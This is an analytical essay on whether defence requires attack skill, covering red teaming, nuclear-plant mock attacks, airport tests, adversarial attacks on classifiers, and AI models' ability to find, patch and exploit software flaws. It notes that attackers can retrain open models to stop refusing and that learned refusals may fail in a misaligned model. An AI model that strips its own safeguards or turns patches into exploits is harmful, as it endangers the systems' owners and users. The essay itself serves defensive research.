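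The agents did not need to carry out the attacks, because Microsoft's researchers had already done that and given them the logs. A smaller experiment suggests that weaker models also fell short partly for reasons other than a lack of knowledge about attacks. Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini written advice from experts on how to investigate and write rules, and its score rose from 0.37 to 0.43. It became twice as good at naming the right technique but no better at running and refining searches of the logs, which accounted for much of its remaining gap with the full GPT-5.

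## Testing a defence by attacking it

Microsoft's researchers could score the AI agents' detection rules only because they had carried out the attacks themselves. Many practitioners similarly think that no defence deserves much confidence until someone able and motivated has tried to break it. This is probably the best argument for premise 1, because it applies even to designers who know a lot about attacks.

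Designers have usually dealt with every attack they thought of, so their own tests tend to pass whether or not the system has a serious flaw. As an invented example, suppose half of all new defences have such a flaw, and a designer's test would find it only 20% of the time. If that test finds nothing, the chance that the defence is sound rises from 50% to about 56%. If a skilled outsider who would find the flaw 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance rises from 50% to about 91%. In a real case, Boeing's engineers were confident in their helicopter's software until a red team compromised it within an hour.

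### From scope to retest

Suppose the clinic hires a red team. The table shows what happens at each stage and what knowledge ends up on file.

| Stage | What happens | Knowledge on file afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and rules | The clinic names the machines that the testers may attack, forbids anything that would stop appointments, and decides which staff will know | System knowledge (what matters most) and knowledge of adversaries (whom the testers should imitate) |
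| Planning | The testers study the site and choose ways in | Suspected weak points, and the techniques that might work on them |
| Attack | They try to get in, adjust when something fails, and note which alarms go off | Confirmed weak points, working exploits and any passwords they found |
| Report | They explain how they got in and what would have stopped them | The same weak points, in an order that a reader can follow |
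| Fix | The technician removes the flaws | System knowledge of what changed |
| Retest | The testers repeat the attack and try close variations | Evidence that the fix works, or a new weak point |

The testers need attack skill mainly for the attack and the retest, but the exploits they save let others use some of that skill later. The technician could rerun a saved exploit after every software update to check that the flaw hasn't returned, even without being able to write one.

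Testers can also leave behind a way into the system. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes an exercise in which a CISA red team got into an organisation through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely. Another company had left it there after an earlier security assessment.

Exercises differ in how much the defenders know beforehand. In early 2023, CISA attacked a federal agency's network without notice, to see how long a foreign government's hackers might stay there undetected. The testers worked directly with the agency only after this long simulation. Advance warning would have made the simulation a poor measure of how alert the agency's staff normally were.

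### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at nuclear power plants with mock attacks called *force-on-force* exercises. Each plant must be able to defeat a *design basis threat*, a threat model written into federal rules. *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, the eCFR's online text of those rules, describes attackers who are well trained, willing to die and may have help from an insider. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and know enough to identify the equipment they need to destroy. A more detailed description of the attackers is not public.

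NRC inspectors spend a week touring the plant, studying its defence plan and working through possible attacks in tabletop exercises. They use what they learn to write the attack scenarios, which a mock enemy force then rehearses for two weeks. In the final week, the force attacks a second team of guards while the regular guards continue to protect the plant. Both sides use blank rounds and laser equipment that registers hits. The attackers win if they reach and pretend to destroy enough equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

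The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel facility. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. In a marginal exercise, the guards lose some but not all of the equipment the attackers need. Three more exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. From 2018 to 2025, the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, with never more than two in a year.

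Plants did much worse in the 1990s. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, although they had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has criticised the regulator for decades. He agrees that performance has improved a great deal since then. It is hard to know how much the exercises contributed, because the NRC also raised the standards plants had to meet after the attacks of September 2001.

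Ordinary inspections find more problems than force-on-force exercises do. In 2025, cybersecurity inspections at power plants produced 41 findings, and force-on-force inspections produced five. But the NRC says the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are not easy to see in the plants' written plans. For example, its observers have advised guards on how to move and identify targets without shooting one another.

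The guards and the people planning the attack both need to know which equipment matters. A *target set*, as the NRC uses the term, is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage. For instance, if either of two pumps could keep a reactor cool, attackers would have to disable both, so the guards would need to save only one.

In the US, eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* restricts access to lists and locations of vital equipment and to details of uncorrected weaknesses. People may see this information only if their work requires it and they have passed a background check. They must lock up unattended documents and may not process them on a computer connected to a network that unauthorised people can use.

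The design basis threat already assumes that attackers know what to destroy, so a plant has to prepare for them anyway. Secrecy can still make such attackers less common, because the list would save an attacker a good deal of engineering analysis.

The list also stays dangerous for longer than most of what a red team finds. Once a plant corrects a weakness, the rules allow officials to consider releasing the details, after weighing the effect on plants with similar security systems. But the reactor will still need its cooling equipment after any such correction. The list is system knowledge, and the guards would need it even if nobody ever tested them. Some of the most dangerous knowledge at a nuclear plant therefore comes from understanding the plant rather than from practising attacks on it.

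### Airport checkpoints and two networks

Some successful tests need very little attack skill. In 2015, undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the ABC News report *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who then searched him missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

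The full results are secret, so the figure of 67 comes from officials who had heard about them. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, called the results "disappointing and troubling" in his testimony to Congress, *TSA* (Roth, 2015). He said the tests took place at eight airports, but ABC News reported dozens.

He also says that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". Two years earlier, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had described its red-team testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly what its procedures were. Expertise like that might excuse some failures, but these auditors didn't have it. If unskilled testers can get through, the defence probably has serious weaknesses, but if they can't, that is little evidence that it is strong. A skilled team is therefore most useful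 when a defence is already fairly good.

In 2024, GAO investigators tried to take prohibited items such as blades and batons into US federal buildings, and guards missed them in about half of 27 tests (GAO, 2025). The guards' agency had got similar results from its own covert tests, so it already knew about at least some of the problem.

A red-team exercise can also show why one defence works better than another. In August 2026, CISA published the results of simultaneous attacks on two organisations, a government services body and a water utility. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the testers used nearly identical methods and eventually took control of both networks. The government services body never noticed, while the utility caught the break-in early and isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

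The testers took control of the utility partly because of how the test was designed. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA as saying that the utility forced the agency's testers into an "assume breach" exercise, in which testers continue as though an attacker had already got inside. This is a sensible way to test the inner defences, but it makes the final results for the two organisations not equivalent.

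The government body had thousands of false alarms. Its staff looked at some alerts caused by the real attack, but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it was for. WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and giving staff the authority to act quickly. Two organisations are too few to prove this explanation, but it fits the details of what went wrong. The testers needed attack skill to run the comparison, while the government body seems to have lacked system knowledge and clear authority.

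### Image classifiers that passed their designers' tests

Machine learning has an unusually clear record of designers overestimating their defences. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mistake one object for another. Others then published many defences, with tests that seemed to show they worked.

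An attack program usually finds a harmful change by calculating how the classifier's answer would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. These measurements form the *gradient*, which the program uses to choose whether to lighten or darken each pixel. If a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to a coarser scale, a slight change usually makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the program can't use it to choose. The defence passes the test, but changes that cross a rounding boundary can still fool the classifier.

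*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making gradients useless. The researchers designed attacks to get around this, for example by replacing a rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. They completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

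An attack designed for a particular defence is called an *adaptive attack*, and researchers proposing new defences began to include some in their own tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) broke or greatly weakened all 13 of the published defences they examined, even though the designers of most had tried to test them this way. Those designers knew the general techniques and had every opportunity to attack their own work. They may have lacked skill, or may not have tried as hard to break their defences as to build them.

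Later work on image classifiers made real but slower progress, partly by training on altered pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on a common collection of small pictures under a standard set of strong attacks. Ordinary classifiers label nearly all of these pictures correctly when they are unaltered. Language models have been similarly hard to defend. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

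### Certified robustness

Some researchers responded by trying to prove that their defences work instead of waiting for someone to break them. *Certified robustness* is a guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter a classifier's answer for a particular picture. Like the cryptographers' definitions, it covers every method of attack.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get this guarantee by a vote. Their program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and chooses the most common label. If an attacker alters the original slightly, the range of noisy copies the program is likely to produce barely changes. The vote can shift only a little, so the chosen label stays the same if its majority was large enough.

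Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p, where p is more than half. No change smaller than R can then alter the result, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under it to the left. If σ is 0.5, R is about 0.64 when p is 0.9 and about 1.16 when p is 0.99. R is zero when the vote is evenly split.

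The researchers measure the size of a change by putting brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring the change in every value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A typical picture in these tests has about 150,000 values. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, would alter each by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. An attacker could also make a change of the same size by moving a single value halfway across the scale.

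The guarantee reduces accuracy, because noise makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of pictures. Their classifier labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, against about 76% for an ordinary classifier of the same design. Certifying one picture also took about 100,000 noisy copies. Better methods reduced the loss of accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the share of pictures with a guaranteed correct label from 49% to 71%.

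The certificate covers only changes up to the stated size, and many obvious changes are far larger. Turning a photograph slightly or putting a sticker on a road sign changes thousands of values by a large amount. The designers did not need to know how attackers search for harmful changes, but they had to decide which changes to guard against. A red team might help them decide by pointing out that real attackers would use stickers.

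### What a passed test leaves open

A successful attack proves that a defence has a flaw, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that it has none. If a defence would fail against a fraction f of possible attacks, and the testers choose n attacks at random, it will pass every test with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

A plant that would fail against 10% of the attacks it is supposed to withstand would pass two exercises 81% of the time. If only 1% of attacks would succeed, testers would need 299 exercises to have a 95% chance of finding one. Good testers do better because they aim at probable weaknesses, as the NRC's inspectors do. But a real attacker will also aim at weaknesses, so the failure rate among randomly chosen attacks may greatly understate the danger.

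The tests also miss any threats that the threat model leaves out. Lyman says that NRC never required plants to defend themselves against attacks by aircraft or drones, so a plant could pass every exercise without being ready for such an attack. During the two weeks before an exercise, the plant may object that a scenario goes beyond the design basis threat. A regulator might reasonably leave out a threat that guards can't stop, and Lyman himself writes that there are no practical protective measures against a hijacked jet. But passing the exercise then provides no reassurance about that threat.

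Staff who know about a test may also behave differently. GAO found that at some airports the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint during covert tests run by local TSA staff, which may have warned the screeners. Force-on-force exercises have a milder version of this problem, because the plant has to prepare and provide a second team of guards. The results therefore show how well guards fight when they expect an attack, but are weaker evidence of how they would respond on an ordinary night.

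### Who should do the testing

The tester and the defender don't have to be the same person. Auditors tested the airport screeners, and CISA tested the two networks. In most of these cases the separation was deliberate, because people who run a defence tend to overlook its gaps and may want it to pass.

Nuclear plants show how hard it can be to keep mock attackers independent of the defenders they test. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), plant operators once assembled their own mock attack teams. Separate forces later replaced those teams, but the nuclear industry's lobbying group manages one of the two current forces, and two power companies manage the other. Government inspectors and military advisers supervise both. The NRC treats the separate force, standard equipment and independently written scenarios as its three main protections against conflicts of interest.

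The regulator plans to give up much of this independence. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), a memo recording the commissioners' decision, says that after the current three-year cycle NRC should move to observing a single exercise that the plant conducts itself. The industry had argued that such an arrangement would make better use of plants' expertise. Lyman replies that it gives plants too many opportunities to help the defenders win.

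Both points have some merit. Plant staff know things about the site that an outsider could miss in a week's visit. But outsiders can ask them for that knowledge, while making staff want to embarrass their employer is much harder. The commissioners also want the results of the remaining NRC-run exercises to emphasise learning and correcting weaknesses. If plants took the same approach to their own exercises, staff might be less tempted to choose easy attacks.

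Separating testers from defenders can also go too far. After airport tests in 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted a key red-team finding to 13 people, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Those 13 did not include the leaders of TSA, which would have to fix the problem. Five months after the final report, the inspector general was still waiting for TSA's formal response. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the department and TSA called the inspector general's account misleading and said they had taken all the recommended steps.

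Defenders need to know enough about a weak point to remove it, which is less than the testers know. Zhuo and colleagues' plan for separate attacking and repairing agents relies on this difference. But a repairing agent might fix only the case the tester described and miss a close variation, so the tester would have to attack the repaired version too.

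## Whether AI models can fix flaws without being able to exploit them

Zhuo and colleagues' plan to use separate agents for attack and repair works only if an AI model can be good at repair but poor at attack. Some models were like this in early 2026, but it has since become much less clear that the strongest ones can be.

### Four tasks

People who talk about AI models "hacking" often conflate four tasks. *Finding* a vulnerability means noticing that some part of a program may be wrong. *Proving* it means producing an input that shows the flaw is real, often by making the program crash. *Patching* it means removing the flaw. Building a *full exploit* means turning the flaw into a way to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine.

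How much these tasks differ depends on the flaw. The flaw in the clinic's search box, for example, is unlike one that Carlini and colleagues describe in FFmpeg, software that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices, and one of its internal tables uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame. But slices are numbered from 0, so a frame with 65,536 of them has one numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats empty space as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should use.

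| Task | Clinic's search box | FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Noticing that the program pastes typed text into a command | Noticing that a real slice can have the number that means "no slice" |
| Proving | A search that returns every patient | A video that crashes FFmpeg |
| Patching | A placeholder for the typed text | A limit on the number of slices |
| Full exploit | The same search that proved the flaw | A video that takes control of the computer, if anyone can make one |

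For the search box, proving the flaw exists is already an attack, because whoever runs the proof gets the records. Anyone who can check the clinic's patch properly could also steal records from a site without the patch. With FFmpeg, getting from a crash to control of the computer takes much more work. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from this flaw, yet a programmer can limit the number of slices without knowing how to attempt one. A model could therefore be able to fix memory errors but not exploit them, though this is hardly plausible for flaws like the one in the search box.

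### Separate scores for repair and attack

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) scored AI agents separately on finding, exploiting and patching flaws in the same software. It used 40 real flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Much stronger models have appeared since, but few public tests compare these three skills so directly.

The researchers ran some models inside coding products and gave others only plain text commands. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

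| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-high in Codex CLI, a coding product | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3-high with plain commands | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, a coding product | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with plain commands | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

In Codex CLI, o3-high patched nearly twice as many flaws as it exploited, but the tasks were not equally hard. For patching, the researchers told the agent about the flaw and tested its patch against a single exploit of their own. For detection, they gave no hints and required a working exploit, so the detection score measures both finding a flaw and proving it.

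The tools also made a large difference. With plain commands, o3-high patched only 35% of the flaws. The coding products include tools for reading and editing files, which Zhang, Ji and colleagues think helped with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited more flaws with plain commands than in Claude Code. A product can therefore be much better at patching flaws than at exploiting them, even if its underlying model is quite good at exploiting them.

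Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser in early 2026 gives clearer evidence that a model can be better at one of these skills than the other. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

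The Anthropic team then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the victim's computer. The team made several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and the model succeeded in two cases. Even those exploits worked only because the team had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which limits what a malicious web page can do after it exploits a flaw. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), a real attacker would have had to combine the flaws with others.

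Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The Firefox results are strong evidence that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, but weaker evidence that it was better at fixing them, because Mozilla wrote its own patches.

In separate work on patching, the Anthropic team had tools check whether the original input still triggered the flaw after each attempted repair, and whether the program still did its job. These checks greatly improved the patches. The first requires an input that triggers the flaw, but neither requires a full exploit.

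### Patches without proofs in DARPA's contest

DARPA tested finding and patching on a much larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The lower figures of 77% and 61% in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* come from an earlier count of 70 planted flaws. All these percentages combine the seven teams' results, so they don't show how well any one system did.

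No system in DARPA's contest had to write a full exploit. A team could earn up to two points for proving a flaw and up to six for patching it (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). A proof was an input that made the program behave abnormally, for example by crashing. DARPA's previous contest of this kind, which ended in 2016, had focused on exploitation.

In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its own system had proved that the flaw existed. This disadvantaged systems that were good at patching flaws but poor at finding them, so the organisers dropped the requirement for the final. A system could then score for a patch without proving the flaw itself, as long as the patch withstood the proofs from all the teams.

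Three of the seven systems submitted patches without a proof, but their designers treated this as risky. One system waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch, another waited until half the time had passed, and the third waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. The approach sometimes worked. The seven systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them, including three without a proof.

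Two of the three systems had the least accurate patches in the contest, with 31.7% and 23.3% of submissions correct, while most of the others exceeded 75%. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, so the figures don't show that patching without a proof is mostly guesswork.

Proofs were still very useful to the systems that had them. All seven systems reran a proof against the repaired program, and most also tried a wider set of proofs to catch incomplete patches before submitting. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, also saw evidence that finding a flaw can help a system patch it. So skill at finding and proving flaws probably makes a system better at repairing them.

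Repairing flaws well does not seem to have required the most powerful models available. The security company Trail of Bits avoided high-end reasoning models, divided the work into small steps and used conventional tools wherever they were good enough. Its system came second, although it scored little after the third of the seven phases.

Technical failures account for most of the differences between teams' scores, so a system that scored well on proofs and badly on patches was not necessarily worse at patching. One system earned the second-highest score for proofs but very little for patches, because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted its work.

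### What changed with Mythos Preview

Ben Asher and colleagues warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. A month later, Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, which wrote working exploits 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar jumps on two benchmarks that outside researchers built.

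| Test | What counted as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | A working exploit, with some protections removed | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Running forbidden code through the intended flaw, with protections off | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Running any code in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the usual protections on | 0 | 21 |

The Firefox row counts successful attempts, several of which may have used the same flaw, while the other two rows count flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the model as a step up from earlier ones.

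ExploitBench found a large gap between models' ability to prove that a flaw exists and their ability to exploit it. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but in the standard setup only Mythos Preview turned any of them into full control of the engine. Each model had been given a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixed it, which an AI system that has just written a patch would also have. Most of the models therefore had enough information about the flaws but lacked the skill to exploit them.

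Attackers can use published patches in the same way. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the bug, which attackers can use against machines where the patch has not yet been installed. Making the repairing agent unable to exploit bugs does not prevent this, since an attacker can give the patch to a different model.

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute this new ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model much better at patching. This is the developer's explanation, not the result of an experiment that separated the causes.

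A model that becomes more reliable in general can get somewhat better at proving flaws and much better at exploiting them, even if nobody teaches it anything new about attacks. Suppose that proving a flaw takes three steps, a full exploit takes 20, and the model must get every step right. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of proving the flaw rises from 51% to 86%, and its chance of completing the exploit rises from about 1% to 36%.

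Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source projects show a similar pattern. Across roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview produced 595, roughly twice as many. Mythos Preview also reached the highest level, full control over what the program does next, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

But AI models can still find more flaws than they can exploit. Mythos Preview could not build a full exploit for the flaw it found in the memory-safe virtual machine monitor, and the open-source tests, which covered thousands of entry points, produced only those ten cases of full control.

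### What exploit skill adds to finding flaws

Defenders would have a strong reason to want exploit skill if it had made Mythos Preview far better at finding flaws. Epoch AI looked for evidence of such an effect in June 2026 by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

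The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. After Anthropic gave partners access to the model, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

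The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, were less impressed with Mythos Preview. They had reportedly used several other AI tools to look for flaws before trying it. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than the earlier tools. Curl may have few flaws left after so much searching by people and machines, so his experience is a poor guide to how the model would do on neglected software. But it does suggest that models without Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws were already good at finding them.

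Exploit skill helps Mythos Preview rule out false alarms, but for memory errors, a model with little exploit skill can get much of the same benefit from ordinary tools. Opus 4.6 sent Mozilla 112 reports, and all of them described real bugs, because a program that detects memory errors had confirmed each crash. But not all of the bugs mattered for security, and exploit skill is more useful for deciding which ones do than for confirming that a bug is real. Human experts who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

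Exploit skill therefore seems to make this kind of defence more efficient, but it doesn't seem essential. The advantage is probably largest for flaws that don't cause a crash. For example, no general tool can detect that a patient has opened someone else's appointment, so a model has to attempt this itself to confirm the flaw. The attempt takes little skill beyond what the model needed to suspect the flaw.

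### Agents that only defend

In February 2026, before the Mythos Preview results, Zhuo and colleagues argued that defenders must train agents to attack because the usual protections on AI models fail against anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computers. Such a person can retrain the model to stop refusing, and can afford many failed attempts because each one costs very little and a few successes are enough to profit.

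Zhuo and colleagues propose training an attacking agent in closed practice environments, but they have not tested the plan. They think these environments would suit the training well because a computer can check whether an exploit worked, so the model can learn from thousands of attempts without a person grading them. The developer would test every version of the agent and use the results to decide where it may run. Each tool call and failure would go into a log that nobody can secretly alter.

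The Mythos Preview results weaken Zhuo and colleagues' case for special training, since a model can apparently learn to write exploits without it. The results also make agents that only defend less plausible. Zhuo and colleagues give the reason themselves when they criticise *data filtering* (removing material such as malware and exploit code from a model's training text). They argue that many attacks come from reasoning about a system and writing code, not from memorised examples.

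If a developer removed every mention of SQL injection from a model's training data, the model would still learn from any SQL manual that an apostrophe ends a piece of text. If it then saw the clinic's program pasting typed text into a command, it could work out what would happen when someone typed an apostrophe. It would need to work this out to recognise the flaw. An agent with internet access could also look the technique up.

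This is a good objection to filtering, but it applies equally to their own proposal. If general skill at reasoning and coding is enough to produce attacks, an agent excellent at repairing flaws will have much of what it needs to attack, no matter which examples its developer leaves out.

A developer could avoid this problem by using weaker models for repair. The strong attacking agent would find and prove flaws in the closed environment, then give the repairing agent a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. Older models could already repair flaws fairly well with less information. The agents that patched about 90% of the flaws in BountyBench received only a description, and they exploited between a third and three-fifths of the flaws. Opus 4.6 would be a stronger choice, and it could hardly write browser exploits.

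This would work best for widely used software, because the developer can copy it into the closed environment. Nobody is likely to copy the clinic's booking program. Zhuo and colleagues worry most about small, custom systems like that one, since cheap AI attacks make them worth attacking for the first time. An agent protecting such a system has to find the flaws itself, and many will be like the one in the search box, where proving the flaw means exploiting it.

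Zhuo and colleagues may also mean something less ambitious by a defence-only agent. They write that it would not inherit an attacker's "dangerous action space", which could mean only that it can edit code and run tests but cannot contact other machines. Such an agent would be much easier to build, but the model inside it might still know how to attack.

### Absent and blocked abilities

A model could score low on an attack benchmark because an ability is *absent* or because it is *blocked*. An ability is absent if the model cannot do the task however it is prompted, and blocked if the model could do the task but something prevents it, such as a habit of refusing, a filter on customers' requests or a missing tool.

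BountyBench found that the model o3-high refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI, but only 0.37% of the time in the researchers' own setup, which presented the work as a security expert's legitimate search for rewards. The model was the same in both, so most of the refusals in Codex CLI probably resulted from its instructions, not a lack of ability.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than its other abilities. It also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate uses. The announcement includes no measure of how well the training experiment worked.

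The available scores are consistent with partial success. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model reads a description of a known flaw and has to trigger the flaw. Opus 4.7 scored about 73%, almost the same as the 74% that Epoch AI lists for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was notably better at software engineering. Mythos Preview scored 83%, so a higher score was possible. But Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions lower scores on this benchmark, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

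Opus 4.7 could still carry out attacks. Cheng and colleagues tested in simulation whether Anthropic's models could exploit 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Real attackers had exploited all 12, but the attacks were reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited every contract, and Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit one called Truebit.

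A developer could test selective reduction more directly by training two copies of a model, applying the reduction to only one, and comparing them on all four tasks. The method would be promising if full exploits became rare and patching did not get worse. If patching also got worse, that would suggest the two abilities depend on the same skills. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 cannot settle this because the two models differ in many other ways.

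Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call *unlearning*. They train the model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject but, ideally, as well as before on everything else. A related approach alters the internal activity that accompanies an unwanted behaviour. Zhuo and colleagues object that these alterations often fail in untested situations and are hard to verify.

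A model's failure to answer questions about exploits after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the ability. A better test would be to try to restore the ability, for example by training the model on a few exploits or giving it a textbook. If the model quickly became as good as before, the unlearning probably only hid the ability. Even if the ability had been removed, a model that reasons well might work out the missing techniques again from what it still knows about programming.

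Removing a model's ability to write exploits could also weaken its ability to repair flaws, because both use some of the same knowledge. A model that no longer understood what happens when a program writes outside its memory would be worse at writing exploits, but it would also struggle to recognise and fix the error in FFmpeg. The most promising thing to remove is the knowledge of how to turn a crash into control of the machine, since the contest and the Firefox work suggest that repair seldom needs it. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can remove only that knowledge from a strong model.

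Blocking avoids this difficulty because it doesn't change what the model knows. The separate safeguards on Opus 4.7 work this way. Such safeguards have more to block as models get better at attacking systems. On CyScenarioBench, which requires models to complete whole attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026.

A hospital that uses Opus 4.7 to repair its software therefore has a defender that can write some exploits, with safeguards meant to stop customers from getting them. Those safeguards may be enough to stop criminals who pay for the same service. But premise 2 is about the abilities the AI system itself has, and blocking an ability doesn't remove it. How well a safeguard protects against a misaligned system depends on how it works. A learned refusal is part of the model's own behaviour, so it may fail if the model's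 aims are wrong, whereas a missing network connection limits the system whatever its aims are.

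## The same dispute in biological defence

Governments have argued since the 1940s about whether defending people against biological weapons requires knowing how to attack with them. In 1942 a committee of scientists advising the US government thought it obvious that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense". A British official held that studies of offence were worthless until they were completely realistic. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) quotes both.

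Biodefence officials now call such work *threat characterisation*, which means creating or studying a possible biological weapon to defend against it. It ranges from modelling an outbreak on a computer to making a modified germ in a laboratory. It resembles penetration testing, but a germ that escapes can infect people who had nothing to do with the test.

### Defence with and without a weapons programme

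The US developed biological weapons from the Second World War until 1969. Okutani finds that by then it had stockpiled weapons and run hundreds of tests, but had few usable medical defences and no emergency plans for civilians. This suggests that studying offence does not reliably lead to good defences. The 1942 committee had also misjudged the enemy, since Germany turned out to have no such weapons programme and Japan was using methods the committee had not expected. The programme's only successful wartime vaccine was for rinderpest, a cattle disease, and the researchers solved the main problems of defending against it before anyone considered studying the virus as a weapon.

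After President Nixon ended the weapons programme, an army medical laboratory spent the next two decades developing vaccines and treatments, mostly in the open. Its researchers published more, worked with foreign scientists and helped produce new vaccines. The army prohibited them from developing more virulent strains.

This shows that medical defence can advance without a weapons programme, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge of attack is useless. In 1949 another committee recommended mainly better medical and civil defences, but a year later the military chose to build weapons as a deterrent instead. Poor defences may therefore reflect what the government paid for rather than what its scientists knew. The later laboratory also had some knowledge of techniques and adversaries, although it did not make weapons. It used intelligence reports and studied the germs most likely to appear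 in weapons.

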